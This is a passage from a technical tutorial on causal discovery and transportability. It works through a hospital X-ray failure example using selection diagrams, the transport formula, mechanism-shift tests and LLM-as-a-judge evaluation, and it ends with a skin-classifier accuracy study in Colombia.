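Mooij and colleagues require one assumption, that a single causal model covers the system and its contexts together, and offer three optional ones. The model's graph is a *union graph*, which contains every arrow present in at least one context.

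The first optional assumption is that nothing in the system affects the context. This is usually safe when the context is a hospital's name, but not when it is a treatment that a doctor chose after examining the patient.

The next assumption, that no hidden common cause links the context columns to the other variables, is harder to justify. Mooij and colleagues imagine an experimenter who flips a coin for each plant to decide whether it gets sugar dissolved in water or nothing. If the table records only the sugar, the learned graph will show that sugar makes plants grow. The coin flip was fair, but it also decided which plants got water. The same mistake is easy to make with hospitals. If Hospital 2 bought new scanners in the year it hired new technicians, and the analyst labels the context column "new scanners", the graph will show the scanners causing whatever the technicians changed. The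 label "Hospital 2" is less informative but safer, because it covers everything that differs there.

The last assumption is a convenience that lets the algorithm skip the relations among the context columns. It made little difference to accuracy in the experiments by Mooij and colleagues. A more practical problem is that, with two hospitals, the columns for vendor, country and grading policy may all change together. No algorithm can then separate their effects, but the analyst can merge the columns into one.

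Whether a row is included in the pooled table must also not depend on the values in that row. An archive that keeps only the images somebody complained about would violate this condition.

Finally, the algorithm relies on *faithfulness*, the assumption that variables are independent only where the graph implies it, never because two effects happen to cancel. Suppose a hospital takes half its images on portable scanners, which blur 30% of their images, and half on other scanners, which blur 10%. Its overall share of blurred images is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20, the same as Hospital 1's. An algorithm comparing these two hospitals would find that blur is independent of the hospital and delete the context arrow into blur. Since hospital and blur would each still be linked to scanner type, the algorithm would make scanner type their common effect, as if blurring an image determined which scanner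 took it. An exact cancellation is unlikely, but in a small sample a near-cancellation looks the same.

### Getting directions from the changes

Huang, Zhang and colleagues also add a column for the context in *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (2019). Their method, CD-NOD, can often find the direction of links like the one between scanner type and blur.

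Its first stage finds the links and the changed mechanisms. The context column is useful even if the analyst doesn't care about context arrows, because pooling data without it can create false links. Suppose 10% of patients at one hospital are over 80 and 10% are imaged on the night shift, while at another hospital both figures are 50%. Age and shift are unrelated within each hospital. In an equal mix of the two, 30% of all patients are over 80, but 43% of night-shift patients are, so age and shift look related unless the analysis accounts for the hospital.

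The second stage tries to find the direction of each link. When only one of two linked variables has a context arrow, CD-NOD uses the kind of reasoning that gave B → F above. When both have one, it relies on the principle of independent causal mechanisms. If scanner type affects blur, then the share of portable scanners and the blur rate of each scanner type come from separate mechanisms, so across many hospitals, knowing one should not help predict the other. For the opposite direction, the two quantities are the overall share of blurred images and the share of blurred images that come from portable scanners. Both depend on the scanner mix and the blur rates, so they tend to vary together. CD-NOD measures this dependence for each direction and chooses the direction where it is weaker. If the dependence is strong in both, the method infers that some property of the context affects both variables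 and leaves the link undirected.

This needs more than two hospitals, because a single difference in each quantity can't show whether the quantities vary together. Huang and colleagues also assume that any hidden common cause is constant within each context, as a hospital-wide staffing policy would be. A hidden cause that varies from patient to patient, such as severity of illness, would violate this assumption, but they show that changes between contexts can sometimes reveal the direction of causation even then.

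Huang and colleagues tested the method on simulated graphs of six variables, in which four to six mechanisms changed between contexts. With 600 cases in total, 50 to 100 per context, 98% of the context arrows it reported were real, and it found 89% of the real ones. With 1,500 cases, the figures were 99% and 93%. If an analyst had drawn a context arrow into every variable, about 83% of the arrows would have been real, so the method does avoid false arrows. Missed arrows are the greater danger for predicting transfer, because the analyst will treat a mechanism that changes between contexts as if it were the same in all of them.

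They also applied CD-NOD to real data. In recordings from 25 brain regions, it removed 16 connections that a standard algorithm, run without a context column, had drawn. It also found changing mechanisms in five of ten Hong Kong stocks, and several of the changes fell around the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Both results are plausible, but because the true graphs are unknown, they don't show how often the method is right.

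### Preferring the graph with the fewest changes

*Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) instead uses that hypothesis, introduced earlier, to choose the graph that explains the data with the fewest changed mechanisms.

For blur and failure alone, if the arrow runs from B to F, the mechanisms are P(B) and P(F | B), and only P(B) changes between the two hospitals, from 0.2 to 0.6. If the arrow ran from F to B, the mechanisms would be P(F) and P(B | F), and both would change, as in the backwards factorisation earlier. P(F=1) would rise from 0.10 to 0.20, and P(B=1 | F=1) from 0.6 to 0.9. The method chooses B → F because it requires fewer mechanism changes. Perry and colleagues prove that this works for any two linked variables when exactly one true mechanism changes, whatever the shape of the relationship,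 provided that faithfulness holds and there is no hidden common cause of the kind CD-NOD excludes.

For larger graphs, they define a *mechanism shift score*, which counts how often a variable's distribution given its parents in the candidate graph differs between two contexts, across all variables and pairs of contexts. No graph can score lower than the true one, because when a variable's true mechanism changes, its distribution also changes given any other set of variables. But other graphs may tie with the true one.

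Without using the differences between hospitals, independence tests on scanner type, blur and failure leave three possible graphs. Suppose there is also a Hospital 4, which has the same scanner mix as Hospital 1 and the same blur rates as Hospital 2. The scores are:

| Graph | Hospitals 1 and 2 | Hospitals 1 and 4 | Hospitals 2 and 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D → B → F | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| D ← B → F | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
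| D ← B ← F | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The first two hospitals are enough to direct the arrow between blur and failure, but they leave two graphs tied. Hospital 4 breaks the tie because it shares one mechanism with each of the others, which the analyst can see only by comparing hospitals in pairs. Across all three hospitals, P(D) and P(B | D) both change at least once, and so do P(B) and P(D | B), so a method that checks only whether a mechanism ever changes would still find a tie.

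Perry and colleagues also prove that, with enough contexts, the true graph is very likely to have the lowest score on its own. If every mechanism has the same probability ρ of differing between any two contexts, the chance of this is at least

1 − M × (1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^⌊n/2⌋

where n is the number of contexts, M is the number of graphs that the independence tests leave open, and ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. With M = 3 and ρ = 0.5, the most favourable value, the guarantee passes 95% at 30 contexts. With ρ = 0.1 or ρ = 0.9 it takes 88. The formula is cautious, since three well-chosen hospitals were enough in the table. But it shows that learning is slow both when mechanisms hardly ever change and when they nearly always do. It also assumes that the analyst knows without error which distributions differ.

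The simulations by Perry and colleagues agree with the theory. They used random graphs of six variables, changed half the mechanisms in each context, and first gave the method perfect knowledge of what had changed. As they added contexts, the method recovered the whole graph, while an algorithm that pooled all the contexts could direct no more links than it could have from one context. They then replaced the perfect knowledge with statistical tests on three contexts, each with 500 cases and two changed mechanisms. A test that assumes linear relationships did noticeably worse than more flexible ones. Pooling made few errors but left many links undirected, especially as the number of contexts grew.

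The method identified a single graph from measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells under nine experimental conditions. Most of its arrows matched the accepted network, and the others were in places where researchers suspect feedback loops or disagree about the direction. However, this setting is favourable for the sparsity hypothesis, because experimenters created the conditions by adding particular chemicals to the cells and so had reason to expect a few large changes. Perry and colleagues describe the hypothesis as hard to verify.

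### If everything changes a little

Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, argue that real contexts often differ in many small ways at once, which they call a *dense* shift, as opposed to a sparse one. Their model can be pictured as dividing all possible cases into many small groups and making each one randomly a little more or less common in the new context. This changes every mechanism slightly.

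The model has a striking consequence for triggers. Let q be the share of cases with the trigger, p the probability of failure among them, and δ the overall strength of the shift. For small shifts, the typical change in p (its standard deviation) is

δ × √(p(1 − p) / q)

For blurred images in Hospital 1, the square root is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 0.2) = 1.02. For the overall failure rate, it is √(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.30. If δ is 0.05, the failure rate on blurred images typically changes by about 5 percentage points and the overall rate by 1.5. This is the opposite of the invented example, where only the overall rate changed. Under a dense shift, the failure probability given the trigger is less stable than the overall rate, and it becomes less stable as the trigger gets rarer. Jeong and Rothenhäusler warn that there may be no invariant representation.

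Dense shifts also undermine counting changes, and more data can make the method less decisive. Suppose the failure rate on blurred images is 0.30 in one hospital and 0.32 in the other. With a few hundred images, a test will probably miss the difference, and the mechanism shift score will favour B → F. With about 8,400 blurred images from each hospital, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it does, both directions need two changes, and the score no longer favours either.

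Jeong and Rothenhäusler support their model with gene-activity data from 44 human tissues. They took 1,000 random pairs of genes and measured how closely each pair varied together in each tissue. The measurements in some tissues were linearly related to those in others, with an R² of 0.71 in one case, but between other tissues there was almost no relation (0.02). Their model predicts such linear relations, and they know of no earlier model of distribution shift that does. They also predicted incomes in Texas and Washington with data from California, then added data from Puerto Rico. Their method, which gives each source context a single weight, still had low error after this addition and was more robust than weighting individuals to match the target. These results show that the dense model is useful, but they don't directly test whether a few large changes could have produced the same data.

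A larger body of evidence comes from psychology. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same experiments. For each pair of sites, they predicted the result at one from the full data at the other, adjusting for differences in recorded characteristics such as age, gender, education and political ideology. Their prediction intervals contained the actual results less often than they would have if only those characteristics had differed. Something else also differed between sites, even though the laboratories were trying to follow the same procedure.

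Jin and colleagues found that, on a standard scale, the remaining change was often smaller than the change in the recorded characteristics. They could therefore use the change in recorded characteristics between two sites to limit how large the remaining change could be, which gave reliable intervals much narrower than worst-case ones. They restrict this claim to settings like replication studies, where people try to keep everything the same. It might not hold if one site recruited students and another recruited middle-aged people.

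This is all consistent with the sparse hypothesis, which concerns a graph that includes all the important causes, because a few unrecorded causes could have produced the gaps between laboratories. But an analyst who has recorded only scanner type and blur is in much the same position as Jin and colleagues, and should expect the failure rate on blurred images to vary somewhat between hospitals. The earlier test on skin photographs also supports this expectation, since it found a context arrow into every part of a coarse graph. Rabel and Runge (2026), in *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts*, base their method on the belief that changes are mostly local to single mechanisms, but they too treat this as an assumption they chose.

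How the contexts came to differ seems the best guide to whether the shift is sparse, meaning that only a few mechanisms changed. Sparsity is a reasonable assumption when a hospital replaces its scanners and little else, but a poor one for two hospitals that have developed separately for decades. Many moves probably combine one or two large changes with many small ones. Perry and colleagues point out that their method can still work then, provided the tests detect only the large changes. An analyst can partly check for sparsity by repeating the tests on increasingly large samples. If the number of detected changes keeps growing, the shift is probably dense, and it makes more sense to test whether each change is too small to matter than whether it is exactly zero.

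### Choosing a predictor from an incomplete graph

A condition can be invariant across the source contexts and still mislead in the target, as with the two kinds of blur. *I-SPEC* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2020) gives another example, in which the training hospitals use different equipment but follow the same imaging protocols. A predictor chosen for its invariance may then fail at a hospital that takes more of its X-rays from back to front.

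Their method, I-SPEC, has three steps:

1. Pool the data, add a context column, and learn as much of the graph as the data allow.
2. List the variables whose mechanisms might change in future.
3. Search for the most accurate predictor that those changes cannot affect.

The algorithm in the first step allows for hidden common causes that vary within a context, such as severity of illness, whereas CD-NOD and the mechanism shift score generally assume there are none. Allowing for them makes the graph less complete, because some of the marks on the arrow ends can't be determined from the data. In the second step, the user starts from the variables that may have a context arrow, and can leave out changes that seem harmless or add ones that never occurred in the data, such as a new way of positioning patients.

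In its third step, I-SPEC predicts what the outcome would be if the listed variables were set from outside, as in a hard intervention. Such a prediction doesn't depend on how those variables normally arise, so it stays valid when their mechanisms change. Hidden causes can make it impossible to calculate from the recorded data, so the algorithm keeps only the candidate predictions that it can calculate in the same way for every graph the first step left open. It then chooses the one that does best on held-out data. Subbaswamy and Saria prove that this method covers every predictor that a search for stable feature sets could find, and some more accurate ones. The basic search goes through all subsets of the features, so it has the same scaling problem as invariant causal prediction.

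The I-SPEC paper applies the method to predicting deaths in a large healthcare dataset and reports that the resulting models worked well in new environments. I-SPEC's guarantee covers only the changes the user listed, and it holds only if the target has the same causal graph as the sources.

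## Forecasting a failure rate in a new context from the graph

Suppose a new hospital, Hospital 3, wants to predict how often the X-ray software will fail there before anyone has counted its failures. In this example, it replaces the earlier Hospital 3, where blur made no difference. One in six of its images comes from a portable scanner, and 40% are blurred.

The graph learned from Hospitals 1 and 2 has context arrows into scanner type (D) and blur (B) but none into failure (F). If we assume the same is true of Hospital 3, we can forecast its failure rate without any labelled failures from that hospital.

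### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out a theory of when a finding from one population applies to another, which they call *transportability*. Their main tool is the *selection diagram*, which is the causal graph that source and target share, with context arrows added.

The analyst draws an arrow into each variable unless there is reason to believe that its mechanism is the same in both contexts, so each missing arrow is an assumption that must be justified. If every variable has such an arrow, the diagram allows no transfer. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that drawing a selection diagram takes more knowledge than drawing the causal graph of a single population.

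Source data can supply some of that knowledge. *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization* gives conditions under which invariances in the source data can replace a known graph when judging whether a classifier will generalise. But someone still has to ask the staff at Hospital 3 whether it runs the same software version, grades errors by the same standard and handles the software's output in the same way, because an algorithm can't determine this from Hospital 1 and 2 data alone.

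### The transport formula

Let V be a set of recorded variables such that F is independent of the context given V. Then:

P_target(F) = Σᵥ P_target(F | v) × P_target(v)

= Σᵥ P_source(F | v) × P_target(v)

The first line holds for any two variables, because an overall rate is the average of the rates in each group, weighted by group size. The second line uses the independence condition to replace the target's failure rates with the source's. It also requires every value v in the target to occur in the source. With V = {B}, the forecast for Hospital 3 is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15.

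To check the condition on the diagram, the analyst looks for paths from the context to F that V leaves open. Blur blocks all of them, but scanner type doesn't, because the context also affects blur directly. An analyst who used scanner type, with Hospital 1's failure rates of 0.175 for portable images and 0.081 for others, would forecast about 0.10 instead of 0.15. Adding variables isn't always safer, as the correction-slip example showed.

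Pearl and Bareinboim show that how a result transfers can depend on what a recorded variable stands for. Suppose researchers run an experiment in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York. If New Yorkers are older and the researchers recorded age, they can weight the effect in each age group by New York's age distribution. But suppose they recorded only language proficiency, which is correlated with age but doesn't affect the outcome, and proficiency differs between the cities. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if New Yorkers are the same age but learn languages earlier, but it may need adjusting if they are older. The researchers can't tell from the recorded data which is true.

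The same thing could happen with blur. Perhaps only 20% of Hospital 3's images are really blurred, the same share as at Hospital 1, but its technicians tick the "blurred" box for 40%. The true failure rate would be 0.10, but the formula would give 0.15. Someone from Hospital 1 could probably find out whether this has happened by looking through a few dozen of the ticked images.

### What data the target must supply

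If no context arrow leads into F or anything that affects it, the analyst needs no data from the target. A hospital that differs from Hospital 1 only in its billing system should have the same failure rate, 0.10. If context arrows lead into the causes of failure but not into F itself, the analyst needs unlabelled cases from the target, meaning images with their recorded features but no verdict on whether the software was right. If a context arrow leads into F, the analyst needs target cases labelled for failure.

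*From Statistical Transportability to Estimating the Effect of Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2019) gives a similar example from advertising. A company knows how often customers buy after seeing each advertisement format, and wants to predict this for a new country. Age affects both the format people see and how readily they buy. If only the age distribution differs, the company can adjust for this using census data. If it chooses formats differently in the new country, it also needs to know which formats each age group sees there. If people of the same age respond differently to the same format, it needs local sales data.

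A forecast can also depend on a variable that isn't in the question. To forecast the failure rate of Hospital 3's portable images, we need to know how many of them are blurred. If 90% are, the forecast is 0.275, as at Hospital 2. The share of images that come from portable scanners doesn't affect this forecast.

In larger graphs it can be hard to see whether a formula exists. Correa and Bareinboim give an algorithm that takes the graphs, complete source data and data on whichever variables are recorded in the target, and they prove that it finds a formula whenever one exists. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) treats the corresponding problem for experiments in one source. Both algorithms are complete, so when either fails, there are two causal models that fit the diagram and all the available data but give different answers for the target,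 and more data of the same kind could not distinguish them.

These proofs assume the diagram is correct, so their conclusions may not hold if an arrow is missing. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that stronger assumptions, for example that an effect only ever goes in one direction, can permit some forecasts that the diagram alone doesn't.

Labelled failures are the most expensive data to collect. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025) show in *Adapting, Fast and Slow* that when the mechanism producing the outcome has changed and could now be anything, even a large source dataset doesn't help, and the error shrinks only with more labelled cases from the target context. Hospital 3 might have to label about 380 blurred images to estimate the failure rate on them to within five percentage points.

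Choosing between known possibilities takes fewer labelled images. About 60 are enough to tell a rate of 0.30 from a rate of 0.50, with a 5% chance of error either way. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim develop this idea into an algorithm that builds candidate predictors from mechanisms learned in the source and uses a small labelled sample from the target to choose one. The algorithm learns quickly when a few source mechanisms together reproduce the target's behaviour, and slowly when no source mechanism matches.

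### If the failure mechanism has changed

Suppose that at Hospitals 1 and 2 a second reader checks every blurred image and catches some of the software's errors before anyone records them as failures. Hospital 3 has no second reader, and 50% of its blurred images end in a recorded failure. Its true failure rate is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23, about 50% higher than the forecast.

The unlabelled data can't reveal the error, because the scanners and images are the same with or without a second reader. The formula would give 0.15 even with a million images. The hospital can discover the error by labelling failures, or by asking how the other hospitals handle blurred images.

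If the hospital knows that the second reader is missing but not how much this matters, the failure rate on blurred images could be anything from 0 to 1. The forecast for the overall failure rate is then a range, from 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 to 0.03 + 0.4 = 0.43. This range relies on knowing that the second reader checked only blurred images. Without that knowledge, a context arrow into F would leave the rate on sharp images open too, and the range would be 0 to 1.

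Further assumptions can narrow the range. A missing reader can hardly reduce the number of failures, so the rate on blurred images should be at least 0.30, which narrows the range to between 0.15 and 0.43. Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, calculate intervals from assumptions of this kind. The user states how far the changed mechanisms might have moved and, optionally, in which direction. In tests on simulated data and one ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true value when the user allowed for a large enough change. Where the intervals were informative both with and without a stated direction, stating it made them several times narrower.

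Choosing how much change to allow is difficult. If the analyst assumes that Hospital 3's rate on blurred images is within 0.15 of the sources' 0.30, the forecast is 0.09 to 0.21. This range excludes the true rate of 0.23, even though it is narrow enough to look useful.

Felekis and colleagues also cover targets with no data. Even if nobody has looked at Hospital 3's images, the forecast failure rate is 0.10 to 0.20, provided that the hospital's share of blurred images is certain to be between those of Hospitals 1 and 2 and the failure mechanism is the same.

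A wide range can still be enough for a decision. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends asking whether the proposed action would be justified at every value in the range. If the software is worth using at any failure rate below 0.45, a range of 0.03 to 0.43 is enough for Hospital 3 to go ahead. If the limit is 0.20, the hospital should label some failures first.

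### Using several sources

A target may resemble one source in some respects and another source in others. Suppose Hospital 3 has the same scanners and technicians as Hospital 2, and handles the software's output in the same way as Hospital 1. We can then take the blur rates from Hospital 2 and the failure rates from Hospital 1:

P₃(F) = Σ over d and b of P₃(d) × P₂(b | d) × P₁(F | b)

With one image in six from a portable scanner, the expected share of blurred images is 1/6 × 0.9 + 5/6 × 0.3 = 0.4, and the forecast is again 0.15. Hospital 3 only has to report its mix of scanners, and nobody has to inspect its images for blur.

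In *Transportability from Multiple Environments with Limited Experiments*, Bareinboim and Pearl study this kind of combination when researchers have run different experiments in different populations. In one example, cholesterol affects heart failure through a biomarker. An experiment on diet in one population and an experiment on the biomarker in another together determine the effect of cholesterol in a third, although neither is enough alone. In other graphs, the two experiments help only if researchers run both in the same population. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that their algorithm, too, finds a formula whenever one exists.

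When there is no formula, data from several sources can still limit the possible answers. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a method for calculating the highest error a classifier could have in any target compatible with the source data and the selection diagram. The method describes each mechanism by the ways a variable could respond to its parents. For example, a yes-or-no variable with one yes-or-no parent can copy it, reverse it, or be always yes or always no. Every candidate model must reproduce the source data and use the same mechanism in source and target wherever the diagram has no context arrow. The method searches these models for the one with the highest target error. This bound is *tight*, meaning it cannot be lowered without more data or stronger assumptions.

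In one simulation, a classifier that relied on the outcome's direct causes and an unstable clue was wrong on 1% and 4% of cases in the two sources, but its worst-case error in a new target was 90%. A classifier that used only the direct causes was wrong 20% of the time everywhere. The best classifier used an effect of the outcome, whose mechanism was assumed to be stable in the diagram, and had a worst-case error of about 5%.

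Jalaldoust and colleagues also applied their method to the coloured digits described earlier, where even a model that reads every digit correctly gets 25% of the labels wrong. They assumed that only the link between colour and label could change. The worst-case error was about 95% for ordinary training and 65% for invariant risk minimisation, both worse than guessing. They then trained a classifier against the worst targets found so far, adding a new one in each round. The first of these linked green to one label, and the next linked red to it, so the classifier learned to ignore colour. Its worst-case error fell to about 25%. They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven because only their method had the selection diagram.

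The method uses neural networks to represent the mechanisms in problems of this size, and the bound is exact only in the limit of unlimited data. The bound will also be too optimistic if the search misses the worst target.

### Four verdicts

For a particular trigger and target, the analysis can end in one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Evidence it requires | Forecast in the example |
|---|---|---|
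| The trigger and the mechanism both carry over | Reasons to rule out a context arrow into F, and unlabelled target cases that show how common the trigger is | 40% of images blurred: 0.15 |
| The mechanism carries over, but the trigger is rare | The same reasons, and enough unlabelled cases to show that the trigger is rare | 2% of images blurred: 0.055 |
| The mechanism has changed | Labelled failures from the target, or a known change in how failures arise | 0.03 to 0.43 until there are labels |
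| The trigger takes values never seen in the sources | Unlabelled cases to reveal the new values, then labelled cases that have them | 10% of images blurred more severely than in any source: 0.12 to 0.22 |

A failure rate that is low because its trigger is rare will rise if the trigger becomes common. If the hospital buys portable scanners and its share of blurred images rises to 40%, the forecast returns to 0.15. A rare trigger also makes the failure mechanism hard to check. The hospital needs about 320 blurred images to confirm a failure rate of 0.30 among blurred images to within five points. When only 2% of images are blurred, it must collect about 16,000 images to find that many.

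A changed mechanism is the easiest verdict to miss, because unlabelled data look the same whether or not the mechanism has changed. A known difference, such as a missing second reader, is reason enough to withdraw a forecast, but a precise new forecast requires labelled failures. The next section explains how to test for a change once labels are available.

Unlabelled data does reveal values that are absent from the sources. In the table's last row, 60% of Hospital 3's images are sharp, 30% have a level of blur found in the sources, and 10% are blurrier than that. The first two groups contribute 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.12 to the failure rate, and the remaining 10% could add up to 0.10, giving a range of 0.12 to 0.22. If severe blur is at least as harmful as ordinary blur, the range narrows to 0.15 to 0.22. A forecast also needs a version of V that is recorded in both contexts, which a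 later section discusses.

### Evaluating AI systems and AI-assisted work

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, apply the same reasoning to ratings of chatbots. A developer wants to know how helpful or harmful future users would find a system's answers, but only has ratings from crowdworkers. These raters may be younger and better educated than the users, may have seen different conversations, and may have left some unrated. A language model can rate every conversation cheaply, and can do so in the role of a person of a given age or background, but its ratings are an imperfect substitute for human ones.

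The developer could train a model to predict human ratings from the rater's characteristics, the conversation and the language model's rating, and average the predictions over the target. This is the transport formula with a fitted model in place of a table. Another option is to give more weight to the human ratings that best represent the target. Guerdan and colleagues combine the two:

estimate = average prediction in the target + weighted average of (actual − predicted) in the source

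In the hospital example, suppose a model trained at Hospital 1 predicts that 20% of blurred images fail, when 30% do. Its forecast for Hospital 3 is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.11. Blurred images make up 20% of images at Hospital 1, and their failure rate is 0.10 higher than predicted. They get a weight of 2 because blur is twice as common at Hospital 3. The correction is 0.2 × 2 × 0.10 = 0.04, which raises the estimate to 0.15. If the predictions had been right, the correction would have averaged zero whatever the weights. The method is called *doubly robust* because it works if either the predictions or the weights are good enough.

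It does not protect against a changed mechanism. Without the second reader, the estimate would still be 0.15, but the true rate would be 0.23. Guerdan and colleagues assume that people with the same recorded characteristics would, on average, rate the same content the same way in source and target.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how often the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true average rating. On DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for harm, the intervals contained it 86% of the time, averaged across different sizes of shift and dropout. That is short of the intended 95%, but well above the 40% for the best earlier method and the 0% for the language model's ratings alone. On PRISM, another set of conversations, the figures were 93%, 66% and 0%, though GPT-5 had generated the "human" ratings there. Much of the gain came from estimating the weights in one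 step. When they estimated the difference in populations and the chance of a missing rating separately, the DICES figure fell to 32%.

In software engineering, *Transfer Learning for Performance Modeling of Configurable Systems* (2019) used selection diagrams to check whether findings about a system's performance would carry over to another computing environment. The findings carried over between environments that had the same causal graph and a single performance measure.

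*Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (Frattini, Torkar and colleagues, 2026) considers experiments on people, using the example of one that tests whether generative AI helps developers find defects in code. In this example, inexperienced developers benefit most and are the easiest to recruit, so the experiment overestimates the benefit for developers in general.

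Frattini and colleagues simulated 1,000 developers, about 175 of whom took part in the experiment, and set the true average benefit of AI at 16.7 points. Over 50 runs, a simple comparison of participants with and without AI greatly overestimated the benefit, and a linear model that let the benefit vary with experience also overestimated it. Two transport methods came close to the true value. One reweighted the participants, but its estimates varied widely. The other used experience to predict results with and without AI, then averaged the difference over the developers outside the experiment. This second method was more accurate and more stable.

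Frattini and colleagues attribute the linear model's error to its straight-line assumption. But the transport method also fits straight lines, one for each group, so its greater accuracy probably comes more from using the target's distribution of experience. The simulation met the methods' assumptions by design, so it shows that the arithmetic works, but not that experience is the only reason real developers benefit differently.

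Their practical advice is that a researcher who already has a group of students should recruit a few senior engineers before adding many more students. This follows from the need for shared support, since no method can recover the benefit for developers with 30 years of experience if nobody like them took part.

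## Checking the forecast once data from the new context arrive

The forecast failure rate for Hospital 3 was 15%. Suppose its staff have now labelled a sample of the software's results and found that 23% are failures. In this case, Hospital 3 has no second reader to catch errors on blurred images, but the staff don't yet know that this matters. They want to know which mechanism differs from Hospital 1's and how much of the extra failure it accounts for.

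### Testing one mechanism at a time

Schrouff and colleagues developed a test for this, based on the idea of pooling contexts in one causal graph. It has four steps:

1. Draw a causal graph of the task.
2. Pick a variable, and reweight the cases so that its causal parents have the same distribution in both contexts.
3. Test whether the variable's own distribution still differs between the contexts.
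4. If it does, add a context arrow into that variable.

Step 2 weights each case in proportion to 1 / P(parents | context), so that every combination of parent values counts equally. Blur is the only parent of failure. At Hospital 1, 20% of images are blurred and 80% are sharp, so a blurred image gets four times the weight of a sharp one. At Hospital 3, where 40% are blurred, a blurred image gets 1.5 times the weight of a sharp one. After reweighting, blurred images make up half the total weight at both hospitals.

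| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 3 as forecast | Hospital 3 without a second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Failure rate after reweighting | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.275 |

The raw rates would have differed even if the forecast had been right, because Hospital 3 has more blurred images. The reweighted rates differ only because the failure mechanism has changed, so the analyst adds a context arrow into F. A test at the 5% level would detect this change about nine times in ten with 500 labelled images from each hospital, but only about one time in three with 100 from each.

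When a variable has many parents, the analyst can't just count cases. Schrouff and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict the context from the parents, and turn its probabilities into weights. They use one part of the data for this and another for the test, and repeat the test on random resamples. They cap the weights at 10, because otherwise a few extreme cases can dominate the result.

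The test compares averages, so it can miss a real change. If 25% of blurred images and 10% of sharp ones failed at a hospital, the hospital's reweighted rate would also be 0.175. Photographs also have to be simplified, so Schrouff and colleagues summarise each one by the output of a model trained to predict the diagnosis. The test can't detect any difference that this summary leaves out.

When the test compared random samples from the same dataset of skin photographs, it gave false alarms in 2% to 8.5% of runs, close to the intended 5%. When some of the younger acne patients were removed from one sample, it correctly found changes in age and diagnosis but none in the images.

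In another check, Schrouff and colleagues shuffled the diagnoses at random. The test found a change in 19 of the 27 diagnostic categories and none in the images. They count the image result as correct because nobody had altered the images. However, their graph has an arrow from diagnosis to image, and after the shuffle a case labelled "acne" was no more likely than any other to show acne. The distribution of images given the diagnosis had therefore changed, and the test seems to have missed this change.

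### When errors and fairness gaps should stay the same

The finished graph also shows which performance measures should carry over. Schrouff and colleagues list conditions under which three of them do. The first is the probability of an error given the model's inputs. The second, the *demographic parity gap*, is the largest difference between groups, such as age groups, in the model's average output. The third, the *equalised odds gap*, is the same difference, measured only among people with the same true outcome.

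| Measure | Stays the same if | For an X-ray model |
|---|---|---|
| Error given the inputs | The outcome is independent of the context, given the inputs | Patients with the same X-ray are equally likely to have pneumonia in both hospitals |
| Demographic parity gap | The inputs are independent of the context, given the group | Older patients' X-rays have the same distribution in both hospitals, and so do younger patients' |
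| Equalised odds gap | The inputs are independent of the context, given the group and the outcome | The same holds separately for patients with and without pneumonia in each age group |

The condition for errors applies to patients with the same inputs, so the average error rate can still rise if difficult inputs become more common, as it did between Hospitals 1 and 2. Having more older patients does not by itself change the demographic parity gap, but the gap may change if a larger share of older patients have pneumonia. Neither change affects the equalised odds gap.

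### A skin classifier in Colombia

None of these conditions held in the skin-photograph study described earlier. Schrouff and colleagues trained the model on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two American states. They tested it on 1,924 other cases from that service and on the 1,843 Colombian cases. They counted a prediction as correct if the true diagnosis was among the model's top three. The figures below are averages over ten training runs.

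| Age | Accuracy, United States | Accuracy, Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% |

This is the rise in the age gap mentioned earlier, from 1.05 to 12.86 points. Someone who tested the model only on American patients could reasonably have called it fair.

The data show the changes in age, diagnosis and images that the tests had found. The median age was 40 in the American data and 44 in the Colombian data. Among older women, eczema and psoriasis were more common in the American cases, and actinic keratosis, a patch of sun-damaged skin, was more common in the Colombian ones. For older women with seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, the American cases had a median of three photographs and the Colombian ones had five.

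The different mix of diagnoses probably doesn't explain the whole age gap. Accuracy on seborrhoeic keratosis rose with age in Colombia, although overall accuracy fell, but it did not rise with age in the American data. A change in how common each diagnosis is would not produce that pattern, but there were few patients.

Schrouff and colleagues also tested the model on 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. Accuracy there ranged from 87.5% for the youngest adults to 66.2% for the oldest. After adjustment for age and sex, 25 diagnostic categories differed in frequency from the American data, compared with three in the Colombian data. The larger sample may explain part of this difference, since it makes small changes easier to detect. The clinics had also confirmed some diagnoses by biopsy, so the standard for a correct diagnosis may have differed too, which the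 test can't detect.

Adding the Australian data to the training set did not solve the problem in Colombia, where the age gap in how often the model's first guess was right went from 11.5 points to 11.4.

### A fairness correction in intensive care

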